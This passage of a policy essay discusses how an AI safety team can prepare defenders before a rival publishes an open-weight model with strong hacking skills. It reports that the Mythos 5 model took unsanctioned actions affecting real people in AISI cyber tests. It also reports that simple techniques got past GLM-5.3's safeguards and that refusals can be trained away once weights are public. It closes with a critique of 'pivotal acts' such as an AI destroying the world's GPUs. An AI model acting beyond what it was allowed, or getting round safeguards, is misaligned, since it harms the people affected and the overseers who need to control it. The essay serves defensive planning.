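A's leadership must approve each of these contacts. If the team can't tell which column B belongs in, it should avoid telling B anything that would help an attacker, and start protecting the targets, which makes sense in all three cases.

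### Noticing the system and judging the evidence

Public announcements give little warning. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, four days before that date, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released the weights anyway.

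Four days is too short to fix much software, so a safety team should count its preparation time from when its own model first shows a dangerous ability. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which AISI describes as preparation time for defenders.

Unusual account activity can give an earlier sign. For example, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking ability of Anthropic's Fable model weeks before it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained partly for security work. Employees of B may also come forward with a warning. A's staff should direct them to a lawyer or a public authority and avoid collecting B's trade secrets, because collecting them could get both sides sued and would give B an excuse to dismiss the warning.

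Some responses need much less evidence than others. If a campaign to fix software costs $2 million and would prevent $100 million of damage from a real threat, it is worth starting once the team thinks the threat is more than 2% likely to be real. A public accusation needs far better evidence, because a false one makes B less willing to accept help and makes outsiders less likely to believe A next time.

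The evidence about GLM-5.3 was mixed. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. On Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 was still months behind the frontier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 similar tasks. But K3's failure in July is weak evidence about a later model from another company. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its test deserves some suspicion, but CAISI, which doesn't compete with Z.ai, had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

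### Helping a rival that will listen

Z.ai took some care with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who believed no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

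Two weeks achieved little. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But anyone who downloads the weights can get round all these measures. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

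A safety team that wants to help an open-weight developer should therefore offer methods that still work after the weights are published. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model then resisted considerable later training on the subject. But B would have to use this method from the start of training, so it's no use four months before a release. It also works better for factual knowledge than for hacking, which depends on the same skills as ordinary programming. At that stage, A can instead ask B to delay releasing the weights until the likely targets are ready, or to offer the strongest version only through B's own service.

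A could also lend B a few engineers. OpenAI's promise to assist another project applies only if that project is safety-conscious, so a company that wants to help a careless rival needs a separate policy. The engineers should work only on tests and safeguards, under terms that both companies' lawyers have approved. If B denies the danger, it won't want the engineers, but it might still let a government institute test the model.

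### Giving defenders the stronger model first

The careful company can use its model to help the people whom B's model would endanger. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the company's case that the software industry needed time to prepare.

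Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

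Fixing them went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. Part of the gap was due to timing, because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies, by contrast, used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Flaws get fixed faster when the organisation that finds them also controls the code and pays the engineers.

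In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, partners were also using the model to write fixes and check new code before release. It can also stage practice attacks, monitor for real ones, and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

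OpenAI gave access to more people. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which verified individuals' identities automatically and gave a few organisations more permissive models. In April it added more tiers and gave users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). For its later Daybreak programme, OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen other people's security.

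Wider access protects more systems but gives attackers more ways in. If each approved user has an independent 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 200 users and over 99% with 5,000. But a company can close a leaked account, so a broad programme can still be worthwhile if staff watch for misuse and act quickly.

Denying defenders access to advanced models is risky too. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Claude models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead (CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). In a letter that month, more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. A careful company can meet part of that need by vetting likely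 victims for access before an emergency.

The head start was short. GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August, less than five months after Glasswing began. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this kind within six to 12 months. Z.ai announced one about ten weeks later, though the forecast was about many companies, not just one.

### A timetable for four months

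Suppose company A's team has measured strong hacking skills in its own unreleased model. The team expects B to publish the weights of a comparable model in 17 weeks.

| Week | What A's team does | Who must agree | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down the expected date and ability, with a range for each; tells leadership and government testers | Leadership | Everyone waits for certainty about B |
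| 2–3 | Gives vetted defenders access and scans the most widely used software | Leadership, security staff and the defenders | The list contains only A's large customers |
| 4–8 | Reports flaws privately, pays reviewers, sends B the test and asks it to delay | Lawyers, maintainers and B | Reports pile up unread |
| 9–13 | Concentrates on flaws that could shut down hospitals, power or water | The owners of those systems | The count of reports rises but fixes don't |
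| 14–16 | Helps users install fixes and isolate machines they can't fix | The users | Fixes exist but few people have installed them |
| 17 | Tests B's weights, including with the refusals trained away, and compares the result with the forecast | Leadership and, ideally, a government tester | Nobody reserved staff or computing power |

After the release, the team should keep reporting flaws and watch for attacks, since many systems will still be exposed.

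An example with invented numbers shows where the plan could fail. The scan finds 1,000 serious flaws by the end of week 3. Reviewers can confirm 60 a week, and maintainers can fix 40. Users take four weeks to install a fix, so only fixes finished by week 13 will be in place on release day. In those ten weeks, maintainers can fix 400 flaws, leaving 600. If A pays for enough engineers to fix 80 a week but hires no more reviewers, the number fixed rises only to 600, because reviewers can still confirm only 60 a week. If B releases four weeks early, the original plan leaves time to fix only 240.

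The team should therefore rank the flaws before fixing them. For systems that nobody can fix in time, AISI recommends basic precautions such as strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logs. These can limit an attack even if it exploits an unknown flaw.

### Investments in resilience

Many useful defences take years to build, so a company can't wait until it has a particular rival in view. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments and industry pay for a long list of them, including these:

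| Threat | Investment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on the customers who place them | Make a weapon harder to build |
| Biological | Monitoring for any unusual germ, without relying on a list of known ones | Notice an outbreak earlier |
| Biological | Stocks of reusable respirators, and cleaner air in schools, hospitals and stations | Slow the spread and keep essential services running |
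| Biological | Broad antiviral drugs and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine | Treat and protect people sooner |
| Cyber | Money to maintain open-source software and replace outdated systems | Leave attackers fewer flaws |
| Cyber | Shared security teams for small hospitals, schools and water suppliers | Protect organisations that can't afford their own |
| Cyber | National capacity to handle 10 to 100 times as many flaw reports, each within a week | Get fixes out before attackers act |
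| Cyber | A reserve of control equipment for power grids and water systems | Restore services after a destructive attack |

The American government has adopted some of the same ideas. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for recipients of federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The plan also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI-related security threats. DARPA, the military's research agency, ran a contest for automated software repair. In the 2025 final, the entrants' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43.

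Partial biological defences can together stop an outbreak that one alone would not. Suppose each infected person infects three others. A measure that halves transmission reduces that number to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. Adding a second, independent measure that also halves transmission reduces it to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. Early detection also helps, because there are fewer cases to deal with. If cases double every four days, an outbreak detected 20 days sooner has one thirty-second as many cases.

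These investments protect people no matter who builds the dangerous model, and the biological ones also help against natural epidemics. The respirators would be useful whoever pays for them, but a critic could fairly object that an AI company is asking the public to pay for protection against its own industry's products. That objection is a reason to charge AI developers for part of the cost. Anthropic concedes that plans for resilience against loss of control are less mature. It suggests work on detecting and shutting down AI systems that act outside their developers' control.

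### Where careful AI can hold off careless AI

Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. There is a good argument that he is right about software flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws, attackers can benefit at first but defenders benefit in the end, because they eventually find almost every flaw.

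The table is for a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, where attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance of finding each one. It gives the average number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders haven't fixed.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
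| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the middle column, better AI eventually makes the program safer, but in the last column it only helps the attackers, because the defenders can't fix flaws as fast as they find them. Glasswing's first weeks of open-source results were closer to the last column. Careful AI can therefore keep up in software if defenders get the stronger model first and the organisations responsible for the code can repair it quickly.

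The argument is much weaker when one successful attack could harm everyone. If defences stop 99% of attacks and there are 100 independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 63%. An ordinary computer break-in mostly harms one victim, who can recover and warn others. An engineered disease could spread to everyone from one release, and it could evolve to escape a vaccine. Vaccinating the world's population also takes much longer than updating software, so preventing attacks matters more in biology than in software.

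Defence may also fail if the rival's system is much stronger. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two newer models broke in on every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168. A defender who had tested this network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have thought it secure.

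The test made things easier for the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting point than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Real defenders can also disconnect a machine or restore a backup without matching the attacker's skill.

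But those measures work only if someone notices the attack in time, and the careful company's model may not be reliable enough to take over that job. In one set of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A company that uses such a model for defence should limit what the model can reach and have people approve any action it takes outside the network it protects.

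### A leading project that stops all others

Some people think defence can't hold for ever. If there were a 5% chance each year that a careless developer caused a catastrophe, the chance over 20 years would be 64%. They therefore propose that the first careful project with powerful enough AI use it for one decisive act that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this a pivotal act. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. He uses it to show how drastic the act would have to be, and doesn't recommend that particular one.

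The case for a single illegal act assumes that one careless system could kill everyone and that governments won't prevent this in time. Someone who accepts both assumptions may think the act is better than near-certain disaster. People who expect slower progress, or who think defence can contain most failures, have much less reason to consider it.

Even on those assumptions, the plan is very dangerous. An AI that can disable every rival project would have to be able to overcome the security of many companies and governments. If it were misaligned, it could use the same abilities against everyone, and its developers couldn't fully test it beforehand. Yudkowsky himself thinks a system of that strength would be extremely hard to align. The project would also be relying on its own opinion that it was the careful one. If several projects thought this way, only one of them would have to be wrong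 to cause a disaster, which is the unilateralist's curse again.

The legitimacy objection applies even if the AI works perfectly. Nobody has given a private company the right to destroy other people's property or decide which countries may build AI. Nuclear-armed states might treat the attempt as an act of war. A group able to stop all rival projects could probably also stop elections, courts or anyone who opposed it, and other people would have to trust its promise not to. A state that sabotaged a foreign project would create some of the same dangers, but it would at least be accountable to somebody.

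Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, added in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. If rivals learn that a company means to shut them down by force, they have a reason to hurry, hide their work and refuse the company's help. The company's own staff may also stop trusting one another. He would rather have AI developers show the outside world what their systems can do, so that public institutions can decide on controls and enforce them.

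A company with strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe can take that evidence to several governments at once, offer them its defensive tools, and ask them to use their legal powers against the project. Governments may still be too slow, as supporters of a pivotal act fear. If A's leaders start planning to act alone, the safety team should treat that as a severe risk from its own company and report it to the board. If the board supports the plan, the team should go to a public authority.
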